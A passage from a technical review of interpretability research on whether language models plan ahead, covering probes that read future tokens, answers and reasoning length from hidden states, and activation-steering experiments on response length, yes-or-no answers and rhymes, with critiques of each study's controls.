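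Linear probes on the middle layer predicted the second token ahead correctly about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline based on token-pair frequencies. Transplanting the hidden state into an unrelated prompt and letting GPT-J continue from there raised accuracy to about 48%. The prompt consisted of ten vectors trained to bring out the second token. This method worked best with hidden states from the middle layers, whereas the immediate next token was easiest to read from the last layer.

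In the transplant experiment, however, when the researchers tested a later token, they gave GPT-J the correct tokens in between. To predict "City", the model had both the transplanted state and the words "New York", which are almost enough by themselves. For names of several tokens, the method scored 44%, 42% and 37% on the second, third and fourth tokens, but part of that accuracy must come from the words supplied. Running the trained prompt without the transplanted state would show how much. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are probably easier than average. The linear probes were not given the words in between, so their small advantage over token pairs is better evidence of what a single state contains.

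### One probe for twelve tasks

Xu and colleagues studied the horizon during long reasoning, with a probe called Tele-Lens. For a hidden state $h$, it computes

$$\tilde h = \mathrm{GeLU}\big((h + e_\delta)A\big)B, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde h L)$$

The matrix $A$ reduces the state to 256 numbers, from 5,120 in Qwen3-32B. GeLU is a nonlinear function similar to ReLU, and $B$ expands the result to the state's original size. $L$ is the model's own output matrix, which turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The vector $e_\delta$ specifies which of the next eight tokens to predict.

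The researchers trained a separate version of this probe for each of three targets. The first version predicts the next eight tokens. The second predicts the final answer from a fixed set of 20 tokens, so it omits $e_\delta$. The third predicts the total length of the reasoning and replaces $L$ with a layer that outputs one number.

The researchers chose twelve tasks of three types. The first three tasks in the table need explicit step-by-step work, the next five need reasoning that the wording leaves implicit, and the last four depend mostly on knowledge or reading. They had GPT-4.1 write wrong options for the maths problems so that each had a fixed set of answers. The table shows how Qwen3-32B performed on each task.

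| Task | What the model has to do | Chance | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Average reasoning, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Decide if a digit occurs an even or odd number of times | 50% | 46.8% | 80.9% | 6,390 |
| Cycle | Decide if arrows lead from one point to another | 50% | 45.4% | 96.6% | 11,951 |
| Subsum | Find the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers and give its last digit | 10% | 8.4% | 94.7% | 13,758 |
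| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | 20% | 49.0% | 97.9% | 1,678 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 20% | 39.3% | 97.7% | 6,865 |
| AIME | Harder competition maths | 20% | 33.3% | 76.7% | 39,085 |
| MuSR | Draw conclusions from a long story | 20% | 55.8% | 65.5% | 4,835 |
| Zebra | Solve logic-grid puzzles | 16.7% | 50.6% | 90.2% | 21,306 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense questions | 20% | 77.6% | 82.3% | 2,090 |
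| MMLU | Questions from 57 subjects | 25% | 78.8% | 91.4% | 2,920 |
| QuALITY | Questions about stories and articles | 25% | 92.6% | 97.3% | 2,089 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 20% | 42.6% | 63.8% | 14,793 |

The second model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the researchers trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. Its reasoning became short and regular, averaging about 1,300 characters. The researchers regard its results as an upper bound on planning in these tasks, because a model that has practised a task should be better at anticipating its own solution. But the model is much smaller than Qwen3-32B, so its results aren't a strict upper bound for Qwen3-32B.

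### Parity

In a Parity problem, the model typically goes through the digits one at a time and keeps a running count. Xu and colleagues measured the probability the probe assigned to the final answer just after the model counted each of the last few digits.

| Model | Two digits left | One digit left | All digits counted | Highest value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-trained 7B model | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
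| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The probe is at chance until the count is complete. The running count before the last digit is a poor guide to whether the final count is even or odd, because the target digit is very common in these problems. In two examples from the paper, it makes up 18 of 41 digits and 9 of 14, so the last digit changes an even count to odd, or the reverse, about half the time. To represent the answer one digit early, the model would have to look up the remaining digit in the prompt and combine it with the count. The probe results show no sign of this in either model.

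Once the model has counted every digit, the final count is in the text, and the only step left is to recognise that 9, for instance, is odd. The jump to 0.97 therefore shows that the information reaches one small step ahead. Similarly, in Cycle, the answer became readable only when the model had traced the whole path to the target or gone all the way round a cycle without finding it.

Qwen3-32B does no better than chance on Parity and Cycle when it has to answer immediately, so it is unsurprising that the answer is missing at the start. The result with one digit left is more informative, because the model could presumably have done the remaining work in a single pass.

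### An early signal on knowledge questions

On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, the probe predicted the answer well above chance within the first few tokens of reasoning. On almost every task, though, these early predictions were less accurate than the model's answers with reasoning turned off. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early states contain only a rough impression of the answer, not the result of reasoning planned in advance.

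The comparison supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Tele-Lens reads one token at a time, whereas Boppana and colleagues had to combine many tokens to read DeepSeek-R1's answers to similar questions. A model that has to answer immediately can also draw on every position in the prompt. So the early state at any one token probably contains less than a full answer, but the states at all the tokens together could contain considerably better information than the probe's score suggests.

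### Later tokens and total length

The probe for later tokens also lost accuracy quickly as it predicted further ahead. Xu and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the actual token was among the probe's top five. For the 7B model, accuracy exceeded 50% for the next two tokens and then generally declined. The probe could predict further ahead on Parity and Cycle, where the model's solutions follow a fixed pattern such as a numbered list of arrows. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning is less regular.

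Some of this decline is unavoidable, because the models sampled their responses and no hidden state can contain the outcome of a later random choice. Sampling several continuations from the same position would show the upper limit on how well the later tokens can be predicted. Without that limit, the decline doesn't measure how little the model plans.

How far ahead the information reaches can also change during a response. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) tested a Llama and a Qwen model on generating random samples separated by commas. Hidden states predicted nearby tokens far better than distant ones, but the predictions improved as the models generated more, with the share of variation explained rising to nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1 for Qwen. By then, the earlier samples may have made the pattern obvious, so a predictor that reads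 only the text might have improved as well.

For total reasoning length, Xu and colleagues report unstable and often low correlations between early predictions and actual values. Parity and Subsum were exceptions in the 7B model. They attribute these exceptions to input length, which ranges from 5 to 100 digits in Parity and from 2 to 50 numbers in Subsum. The model works through the input item by item, so a probe can predict a long response just by detecting a long prompt. They argue that this shortcut isn't available in Cycle because the length of the reasoning depends on the path between two points, not on the total number of arrows.

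The contrast is less clear than they suggest. Half of the Cycle puzzles with $n$ arrows form a single loop, and the target is anywhere from 1 to $n-1$ steps away. The other half form two loops of $n/2$ arrows, and the model can go once round the first loop to find that the target isn't there. Both kinds take $n/2$ steps on average. If $n$ is equally likely to be any even number from 4 to 100, the variance of these averages is 200, and the variance around them is about 142. The number of arrows alone would then have a correlation with the number of steps of

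$$\sqrt{\frac{200}{200 + 142}} \approx 0.76$$

If the probe did much worse than this on Cycle, it missed information available from the prompt's length. That would be a reason to doubt the probe as well as the model's foresight.

### Why the length results disagree

Sheng and colleagues used a simpler linear probe before the first token of reasoning and found correlations above 0.8 between predicted and actual reasoning length. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success, since a correlation of that size still leaves large errors and is compatible with Xu and colleagues' claim that models lack a precise estimate. But "often low" and "above 0.8" are still different results, and several differences between the studies could explain them.

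The MATH problems that Sheng and colleagues used vary widely in difficulty, which tends to raise a correlation. Commonsense questions vary less in how much reasoning they need, which could explain the weak results on them. But difficulty can't easily explain the whole disagreement, because Xu and colleagues also tested MATH and don't list it among the exceptions. They used a multiple-choice version, which may have changed how long the model reasons, for example by letting it check the options.

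Xu and colleagues trained each length probe on all the tasks together but evaluated it on each task separately. Such a probe can remove much of its error by identifying the task, since Zebra puzzles take more than twelve times as much reasoning as GSM8K problems, but this doesn't help it rank two problems from the same task. If lengths within each task had a standard deviation of 4,000 characters, a probe for Qwen3-32B that identified only the task would have a correlation of about 0.84 between predicted and actual lengths over all tasks except AIME, which has just 30 problems, and no correlation within any of those tasks. The probe that Sheng and colleagues trained only on MATH had to learn differences between MATH problems.

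The problem with Tele-Lens could be its training data. Its basic form is an unlikely cause, since it is more flexible than a linear probe. For Qwen3-32B, Xu and colleagues sampled 5% of the reasoning tokens, which gave 2.4 million hidden states. If they sampled evenly, at most about 2,200 came from the first token of a response. Tele-Lens therefore learned mainly from states in the middle of the reasoning, while the linear probe learned only from the position on which it was tested.

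The models also differ, but Sheng and colleagues got high correlations in both Qwen and Llama models, so it would be surprising if Qwen3-32B were completely different. Nobody seems to have run both methods on it, though.

None of these explanations has been established. The best-supported finding is only that reasoning length follows input length on Parity and Subsum, so high correlations on those tasks are not evidence of a plan. The training positions and the pooling seem the most likely causes of the rest. Researchers could check this by training a linear probe on Qwen3-32B's first reasoning token, separately for each task, and comparing it with prompt length. Xu and colleagues have released their code, data and models, which should make this fairly easy.

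*LARFT* (2026) adds some support for an early length signal, reporting that information about the final length appears at the first generated token, mainly from about layer 10. However, the paper is about following length instructions. If the prompts stated a target length, the probe could have detected that number rather than an estimate made by the model.

### Grammar, paths and alternatives

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided training a probe to predict a chosen target. They compressed groups of hidden states into codes and measured how closely the codes were related. One network summarised the prompt's hidden states, from every layer except the last, as a number from 0 to 255. Another summarised the last-layer state at a later token as a number from 0 to 63. The mutual information between two codes $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ is

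$$I(Z_A;Z_B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The measure is zero if the codes are unrelated and increases as one code reveals more about the other. The researchers divided each value by the largest in the same experiment, so the results show how information changes with distance but not how much there is in total.

Small 12-layer models were trained from scratch on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar with 64 symbols. The information that the encoding of the prompt contained about later states fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the second, the model received a list of connections between numbered points and had to write a path from point 1 to point 2. The information didn't decline steadily in this task, and on paths with two intermediate points, the encoding contained more information about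 the second point than the first.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might, but the design of the puzzles allows a simpler explanation. In the short version, four routes leave the start and only two reach the goal. The goal has just two connections, one on each of those routes, so the last point before the goal must be one of the two that the prompt lists next to it. A model could represent these two points without working out either route. Adding dead ends at the goal would make this shortcut less useful.

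Each puzzle had two correct routes, so the researchers could also test whether the prompt's code contained information about the route the model didn't write. They compared that route with one of the same length that never reaches the goal. For a model with ordinary next-token training, the code contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the incorrect one on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on long paths. They take this as evidence that models retain alternative answers internally.

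The same shortcut weakens this evidence, because the unused correct route ends next to the goal while the false route does not. A code that recorded the goal's neighbours would therefore favour the correct route even if the model had never represented it as an alternative. The researchers say that mutual information does not directly measure planning.

The broader conclusion, that how far ahead the information reaches depends on the task, is better supported. It may also explain why path-finding and Parity gave such different results. The small models had to write the path immediately, so they needed information about later points before writing the first one. In Parity, the model could write down every intermediate count, so it had little need to represent the answer early.

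### Skipping the reasoning on easy questions

Xu and colleagues used the early answer signal to decide when a model could skip its reasoning. They let the model write five reasoning tokens and calculated how evenly the probe spread its probabilities $p_i$ over the 20 possible answers:

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i \log p_i$$

This value is 0 if the probe assigns all the probability to one answer and 1 if it spreads it evenly over all 20. If the value fell below 0.1 at any of the early positions, the researchers stopped the reasoning and had the model answer directly.

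The paper's introduction reports that Qwen3-32B could skip up to 16.2% of its reasoning with an overall accuracy loss of only 0.03 percentage points. The 16.2% is for CommonsenseQA alone, but the accuracy loss is an average over all twelve tasks, and across those the model skipped reasoning on only 2.8% of questions. It skipped reasoning on 12.4% of questions in MMLU, 3.2% in QuALITY, 1.2% in GPQA and none in the three maths tasks.

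The saving in text is even smaller, because most of the questions on which the method skips reasoning come from tasks with short reasoning. If the skipped reasoning would have been average in length for each task, the method saves about 0.7% of all the reasoning text. It does select suitable questions, though. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.03 points with reasoning skipped on 2.8% of questions, so it fell by only about one point on those questions, whereas turning off reasoning for all of CommonsenseQA lowers accuracy by 4.7 points.

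The task-trained 7B model skipped more, 40.2% on CommonsenseQA and 13.3% on average, and lost 0.47 points overall. Raising the threshold to 0.2 increased Qwen3-32B's average to 6.2%, and the model lost 0.37 points.

The researchers also used the probe to estimate whether the 7B model's final answer was correct. They averaged the probe's uncertainty about the answer over the five positions in each response where that uncertainty was lowest. This gave an average AUROC of 0.69 over nine tasks, compared with 0.60 for the best standard measure of the model's confidence. The selected positions were mostly near the end of the reasoning, where the probe could usually decode the answer, so this method can't identify in advance which questions need long reasoning.

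## Changing response length by steering activations

Steering changes a model's hidden states and lets the model stop on its own, so it can test whether directions in those states that predict length also affect it. A program that cuts off the model's reasoning can't test this, because it changes the length regardless of what the hidden states contain.

### What a steering experiment has to show

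Adding a large enough vector to the hidden states will change response length, if only because it damages the model and makes the text incoherent. A steering experiment is therefore convincing only if adding more of the vector changes length more, subtracting it has the opposite effect, and the responses stay fluent and as accurate as before.

A graded effect in both directions still isn't enough. For a small push of size $\alpha$ along a direction $u$ of length 1, the expected length $L$ changes by about

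$$\Delta \log L \approx \alpha\,(g \cdot u)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $\log L$, the direction in which length rises fastest. The right-hand side changes sign with $\alpha$ unless $u$ is exactly perpendicular to $g$. Adding almost any vector will therefore have the opposite effect on length to subtracting it, and only the size of the effect can make a direction special. Hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction would have about 1/80 of the largest possible effect on average. Researchers should therefore steer along random vectors of the same size and show that these do much less.

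Passing all these tests would show that a direction can control length, but not that the model normally uses it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, sets a higher standard for claims about a model's internal mechanisms. Patching in the relevant state should restore a behaviour, removing that state should destroy it, and the effect should hold on new examples, with patches of unrelated states as controls. For length, removing the natural signal should make responses fit their prompts less well.

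### Steering along a length probe

Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with the weights of their remaining-count probe. The probe reads all layers at once, so they took its weights for one layer, $w$, and added $\alpha w/\lVert w\rVert$ to that layer's activations at every position. They ran all 1,319 GSM8K test problems at each strength $\alpha$, with the same sampling seed. Each cell gives the length relative to unsteered responses, then the share of responses that reached the 1,024-token limit.

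| Strength α | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0.17 / 0.0% | 0.41 / 25.3% | 0.39 / 0.0% |
| −8 | 0.09 / 0.0% | 0.23 / 0.2% | 0.65 / 0.0% |
| −4 | 0.60 / 0.6% | 0.71 / 0.0% | 0.94 / 0.2% |
| 0 | 1.00 / 0.5% | 1.00 / 0.5% | 1.00 / 0.5% |
| +4 | 0.83 / 0.8% | 3.25 / 67.1% | 1.05 / 0.7% |
| +8 | 2.98 / 82.5% | 4.77 / 99.9% | 1.21 / 2.1% |
| +12 | 4.71 / 100% | 4.78 / 100% | 2.99 / 58.0% |

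Steering at layer 24 changes response length smoothly between strengths of −8 and +8, with the mean rising from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. The effect isn't smooth at the other layers. At layer 8, a strength of +4 shortens responses, and at layer 16 the same strength makes two thirds of them reach the length limit. Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 and the range of ±8 after seeing these results, so the effect needs to be confirmed on another dataset or model.

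The failures may come partly from steering with one layer's weights from a probe trained on several layers together. Neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, so the regression may use one layer's weights to correct for another layer, and those weights alone needn't point towards longer responses. Steering with a probe trained on a single layer would avoid this problem.

To check text quality, the researchers measured the average negative log-likelihood per token of each steered response under the unsteered model, where lower values mean more predictable text. At layer 24, this was at most 0.31 for pushes between −8 and +8, compared with 0.18 for normal responses. This suggests that the shortened text was still fairly fluent, but the measure is a poor test of lengthened text. At layer 16 with a push of +12, every response reached the length limit, yet the score was only 0.27,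 perhaps because repetitive text is easy to predict.

The experiments did not measure whether the answers stayed correct, so a solution that is 35% shorter may be more concise or may leave out a necessary step. They also did not include a control that steered along random directions. The paper notes that positive and negative pushes at layer 24 had opposite effects, which is consistent with a specific length direction, but random directions could produce smaller effects with the same pattern.

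### Steering the length of thinking

Sheng and colleagues steered reasoning models with $r$, the average of their four difficulty vectors:

$$h' = h + \lambda r$$

They added the vector at every layer and position, scaled by $\lambda$ from −0.2 to 0.2. Negative values shortened the thinking, and positive values usually lengthened it. The final answer, which comes after the end-of-thinking token, stayed close to its normal average of 370 to 440 tokens, depending on the model. The vector therefore doesn't simply make the model wordier.

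A moderate positive push also raised accuracy slightly in almost every case. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after steering.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.8 → 83.0 | 28.3 → 29.6 | 44.4 → 44.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.2 → 92.7 | 50.4 → 55.0 | 58.1 → 58.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 93.7 → 94.1 | 61.3 → 67.1 | 62.2 → 63.0 |
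| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.1 → 94.7 | 63.8 → 67.5 | 63.5 → 64.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 95.9 → 96.0 | 65.4 → 66.7 | 31.3 → 31.3 |

The largest gains are on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Each model attempted every problem eight times, so the 14B model's gain of 5.8 points is 14 more correct attempts out of 240. The paper doesn't state which steering strength produced these scores. If the researchers picked the best of several strengths after seeing the results, some of the gain is luck.

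Results on GPQA-Diamond show more clearly where the method breaks down. Each cell gives thinking tokens, then accuracy.

| Model | λ = −0.2 | λ = −0.1 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 / 5.7% | 5,251 / 22.3% | 6,998 / 33.9% | 7,876 / 40.2% | 8,380 / 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 / 15.4% | 3,910 / 23.2% | 6,366 / 50.8% | 5,927 / 51.6% | 5,137 / 50.2% |
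| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 / 17.4% | 1,613 / 19.1% | 5,881 / 55.8% | 6,810 / 59.8% | 7,274 / 54.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 / 48.4% | 7,369 / 59.4% | 8,088 / 60.6% | 8,763 / 60.2% | 9,863 / 55.9% |

Guessing would get about 25% of these four-option questions right. At a steering strength of −0.2, three of the models do worse than that, probably because many of their responses contained no valid answer. Steering this strongly evidently damages the models as well as shortening their thinking.

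Steering the 14B model in either direction shortened its reasoning. On coding tasks, steering at +0.2 also cut its reasoning from 7,299 tokens to 6,494. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the size of one vector sets the amount of reasoning.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B was more sensitive to steering, even at strengths ten times smaller. A strength of −0.02 shortened its thinking on MATH500 by only 12% but lowered its accuracy from 82.8% to 75.2%. Steering worked better on easy questions. Sheng and colleagues greatly shortened the models' reasoning on the easiest MATH500 problems and on 100 MMLU questions without reducing accuracy.

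### Does the vector only delay stopping?

A token's logit is the score the model gives it before converting scores to probabilities. Sheng and colleagues found that a negative push raises the logit of the end-of-thinking token and a positive push lowers it. The pushes affected this token much more than the end-of-text token or random tokens. They interpret this effect on the logit as the way the model carries out its plan.

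A simpler explanation is that the vector makes stopping more or less likely at every opportunity, without changing any estimate of how much reasoning is needed. Suppose that a model ends its thinking with a small probability $p$ at each paragraph break. It will write $1/p$ paragraphs on average. If steering lowers the stopping logit by $\delta$, the odds of stopping are multiplied by $e^{-\delta}$, and the average becomes roughly

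$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{p}$$

A $\delta$ of 0.19 would lengthen the text by 21%, and a $\delta$ of −0.43 would shorten it by 35%. These changes match the two ends of Merzouk and colleagues' usable range at layer 24, and they don't require a representation of length. However, the assumption that the odds of stopping are constant fits long, open-ended thinking better than GSM8K solutions, because a short solution has few natural places to stop before the answer.

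Sheng and colleagues tested whether changing the stopping logit alone would have the same effect as steering. They multiplied it by a factor $\gamma$ on MATH500:

- With $\gamma = 2$, the 7B model's thinking fell from 3,393 to 1,013 tokens, but its final answer grew from 386 to 5,795 tokens and accuracy fell from 92% to 56%. It apparently continued reasoning after the end-of-thinking token. In the other four models, thinking length changed by less than 4%.
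- With $\gamma = 0.8$, thinking became far longer in every model, and almost no answers were correct.

They conclude that the changed logit is a result of planning and not its cause. However, multiplying a logit reproduces the effect of steering poorly. If the end-of-thinking logit is 30, a factor of 0.8 lowers it by 6 and divides the odds of stopping by about 400. If the logit is negative, doubling it makes stopping less likely. A fairer test would shift the logit by a constant equal to the average change that steering causes, and compare the length, accuracy and style of the responses.

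Sheng and colleagues report that a positive push raises the logits of words associated with reflection, which they take as further evidence that the effect isn't superficial. But the logit of "Wait" rises by only about 0.0000001 at $\lambda = 0.2$, far too little to matter. The largest change they report is a fall of 0.20 in the logit of "Alright" at $\lambda = -0.2$.

That word may matter for another reason. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's 100 longest and 100 shortest responses to MATH500. The longest tended to open with "Okay" or "Alright", and the shortest with "To" or "First". Forcing the model to start its thinking with "To" made the thinking 5.4 times shorter on average across four benchmarks, while the model kept 60% of its original accuracy. The 32B version's thinking became 3.3 times shorter.

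Steering might therefore shorten a response just by changing its first word. In one of Sheng and colleagues' examples, the unsteered model begins with "Okay, so I have this problem" and the steered one with "First, I observe". Researchers could test this by steering only after the model has written its usual opening.

Researchers could test the stopping explanation directly by steering the model while holding only the end-of-thinking logit at its unsteered value. An unsteered copy of the model, reading the same text, could supply that value at each token. If steering still changed the length, it would have to do so by changing what the model writes.

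### Directions taken from written reasoning

Lin and colleagues found a vector by comparing pairs of responses to the same problem, one concise and one deliberate. They used the first two paragraphs of each concise response and an opening of similar length from the deliberate one. Difficulty can't explain the vector, because the responses in each pair answer the same question. But the hidden states come from text that already differs in style, so the vector may be unrelated to any estimate made before writing.

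They steered only later layers, with positive strengths for concise thinking and negative strengths for deliberate thinking. The table shows the change in average response length, then the change in accuracy in percentage points, over MATH500, AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench (a coding benchmark). The length percentages are calculated from the paper's token counts.

| Model | Strength 16 | Strength 8 | Strength −4 |
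|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −60% / −11.2 | −33% / −2.3 | +21% / +1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −82% / −24.9 | −47% / −6.7 | +32% / +2.0 |
| QwQ-32B | −24% / −3.4 | −16% / −1.3 | +10% / +1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −19% / −3.1 | −12% / −2.1 | +8% / +1.2 |

These results are more consistent than those from the difficulty vector, and they include accuracy at every steering strength. Moderate steering can remove a substantial part of the text with a small loss of accuracy, although the loss grows quickly in the R1 models.

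Lin and colleagues took their vector from the openings of responses, partly to avoid picking up a signal to end the thinking. They also tried a vector from the end of the complete reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, at strength 8, this second vector shortened the 7B model's responses from 6,189 tokens to 5,326, while the usual vector shortened them to 3,712. The usual vector's effect apparently doesn't come from a signal to end the thinking.

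They also compared steering with cutting off the reasoning. For each question, they stopped an ordinary response at the average length of the steered ones and made the model answer in at most ten tokens. Steered responses were 8 to 11 percentage points more accurate, depending on the steering strength. This is good evidence that the vector makes the reasoning more concise and doesn't only end it sooner. Still, a cut-off can interrupt a calculation, so a fairer comparison would be to raise the stopping logit slightly, which could let the model stop at a natural break. The result might be different for Sheng and colleagues' vector.

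Lin and colleagues then varied the steering strength during a response. Their program slows the thinking when the predictions from the model's early and final layers suddenly diverge, and otherwise speeds it up. They treat this divergence as a sign of difficulty. Over four models and four benchmarks, this raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 points and cut tokens by 8.6%. When they chose a strength of −4 or +4 at random for each token, the 7B model's responses became 13% to 17% longer, although these strengths average to zero. A brief push towards deliberation may lead the model to start a check that it then has to finish. If so, part of the effect of steering comes from the text the model has already produced.

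Other methods also change the length of a model's written reasoning. *ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares responses of different lengths and edits a model's weights so that it produces overly short reasoning less often. *Overclocking LLM Reasoning* (2025) steers along a direction that tracks how far the model is through its reasoning. Steering along this direction could make a model finish early even if it had never estimated the total length.

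Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, split hidden states into many separate features and steer with those that distinguish short from long reasoning. They report that this controls the length of the chain of thought. Accuracy should be measured too, because steering can lower it. In their safety experiments, steering raised an average safety score for Gemma-2-9B from 84% to 98% but lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 75.7% to 71.7%.

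### When shorter responses are more accurate

Steering towards harder problems lengthened the reasoning of Sheng and colleagues' models and slightly improved their performance. Lugoloobi and Russell found the opposite effect on accuracy when they steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along their probe for human difficulty ratings. Steering towards "easier" shortened the model's responses and raised its accuracy on both easy and hard MATH500 problems. Steering towards "harder" lengthened its responses and mostly lowered its accuracy, though accuracy on hard problems rose at the smallest steering strength.

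The most likely reason is that this model's long responses differ from those of a reasoning model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is a base model, not trained to follow instructions or to write long chains of thought. In one example, the unsteered model repeated the same meaningless word until it reached the length limit. When steered towards "easier", it wrote a short solution with some Python code and got the right answer. Much of the text that steering removed may therefore have been useless repetition, whereas the extra text from a reasoning model can include checks that catch mistakes.

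The generation settings may have widened the difference. Sheng and colleagues sampled responses at a temperature chosen to prevent endless repetition, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Lugoloobi and Russell used greedy decoding, which is prone to loops, and a limit of 3,000 tokens in their other tests on MATH500. If they used the same settings for steering, a response that got stuck in a loop had little chance of recovering.

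One of Sheng and colleagues' own results supports this explanation. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on R1's reasoning. On MATH500, a positive push raised the distilled model's accuracy by 0.2 points. But on a task that required predicting the output of computer programs, its accuracy was only 8.7% without a push. A push of −0.2 shortened its thinking from 4,682 tokens to 1,972 and raised accuracy to 26.3%, while a push of +0.2 lengthened its thinking to 10,482 tokens and lowered accuracy to 0.8%. According to Sheng and colleagues, the model tends to forget the instructions in overlong responses, and some of these responses get cut off.

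Whether it is better to steer toward longer or shorter responses therefore depends on both the model and whether its additional text is useful for the task. The two studies also used different activation directions, and both could affect things other than length, as the increase in Python code suggests. Lugoloobi and Russell acknowledge that their effect may be specific to this model. Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by steering both 1.5B models along both directions and reporting accuracy separately for responses that finish without looping.

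### Removing the natural signal

All of these experiments add something to the model. To find out whether the model relies on its own length signal, researchers would have to remove that signal. If $u$ is a length direction of size 1 and $m$ is the average value of $u \cdot h$, they could replace each hidden state with

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h - m)\,u$$

This sets the state's component along $u$ to its average and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model uses the signal, responses that would normally be 100 tokens long should get longer and those that would normally be 400 should get shorter, though the average length may not change. Removing random directions should have a much smaller effect.

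Patching could make the test more precise. Researchers could pair prompts that normally lead to short responses with prompts that normally lead to long ones, then swap only the activations' component along $u$. They would have to do this at many positions, because a model can use attention to recover information from the prompt after it is removed from a single token, as seems to happen with rhymes and story characters.

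Even then, a null result would be hard to interpret, because a model may not store its length estimate along one direction. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes yes-or-no questions about cause and effect that Qwen2.5-7B answered incorrectly even though its hidden states encoded the correct causal direction. Adding one average direction to those states corrected only 8 of 42 answers, far fewer than patching in states specific to each question. An average length direction could likewise miss information about a particular response.

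No published study seems to have tried removing or patching a model's estimate of total response length. *ThinkEdit* comes closest because it changes the model's own weights. But it targets a tendency towards short reasoning, which it finds by comparing written responses, so it doesn't show that a model relies on an estimate it makes before writing.

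## Changing answers, topics and format by steering activations

Hanna and Ameisen define planning as requiring a representation to cause both the later content and a lead-up that fits it. Steering experiments on a particular word, answer or topic can test both requirements, because a writer can prepare for these in a way that isn't possible for length. Most steering experiments test only whether the representation causes the later content.

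### Words that change the text before them

Hanna and Ameisen's clearest positive result is about the choice between "a" and "an" before a noun such as "accountant". The researchers broke down the activity of Qwen3 models into features, each of which ideally responds to one concept, and looked for features that were active just before the article and represented the upcoming noun.

They set these features to zero where the model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing the features made the correct article less likely and multiplying them made it more likely, but almost only when that article was "an". This makes sense because "a" is much more common, so a model can usually choose it correctly without representing the noun that follows. Multiplying random features did not help.

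The "accountant" feature evidently works through other features that favour "an", rather than raising the score of "an" directly. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the feature while holding all the others fixed, the effect became much weaker, and multiplying the feature now did harm as often as it helped. This result meets both parts of the definition, but the lead-up is only one token long. Even this was reliable only in the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest whose features they examined. The two smallest models always wrote "a".

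Rhyming couplets met only the first part. At the end of a couplet's first line, the researchers reversed the features for that line's rhyme and strongly activated those for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then ended the second line with the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. This effect is fairly large, since even the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without steering.

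Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. To test whether these changes prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the steered line and from the original line, then had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the changed words did not lead up to it any better than the original ones. However, many lines could end in some word that rhymes with "stayed", so a line may need little preparation for the rhyme.

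The researchers also tested a stricter target, a specific word. In a few couplets, they found features for the word that would end the line, and they activated these features while models continued unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the word, and larger ones more often built a suitable phrase around it, such as "in the night". The effect depended on the steering strength, so it is only tentative evidence that larger models plan a few words ahead.

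### Flipping a yes-or-no answer

Cox and colleagues steered the answers to their yes-or-no questions using the same difference-in-means vectors that had predicted them. For each model and task, they took the layer where the vector $w$ predicted best and changed the hidden state at every token after the prompt:

$$\tilde h_t = h_t + \alpha w$$

They took questions that the model had answered correctly and steered it towards the opposite answer, using strengths $\alpha$ with magnitudes from 2 to 20. A strength of 1 would turn the average "no" state into the average "yes" state, so even the weakest push was twice that size.

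As a control, they steered along random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to $w$, with a new one for each of 50 questions. The probe's direction changed more answers than the random vectors did in all 20 combinations of model and task, in most cases by a large margin. The difference was largest in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B because random vectors had less effect on these models, not because their probe directions worked better.

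Random vectors also changed many of the answers. A damaged model that guesses between two options will change its answer about half the time, and the flip rate for random vectors tended to level off near 50%. So at high steering strengths, only flip rates well above 50% are clear evidence that a direction has a specific effect.

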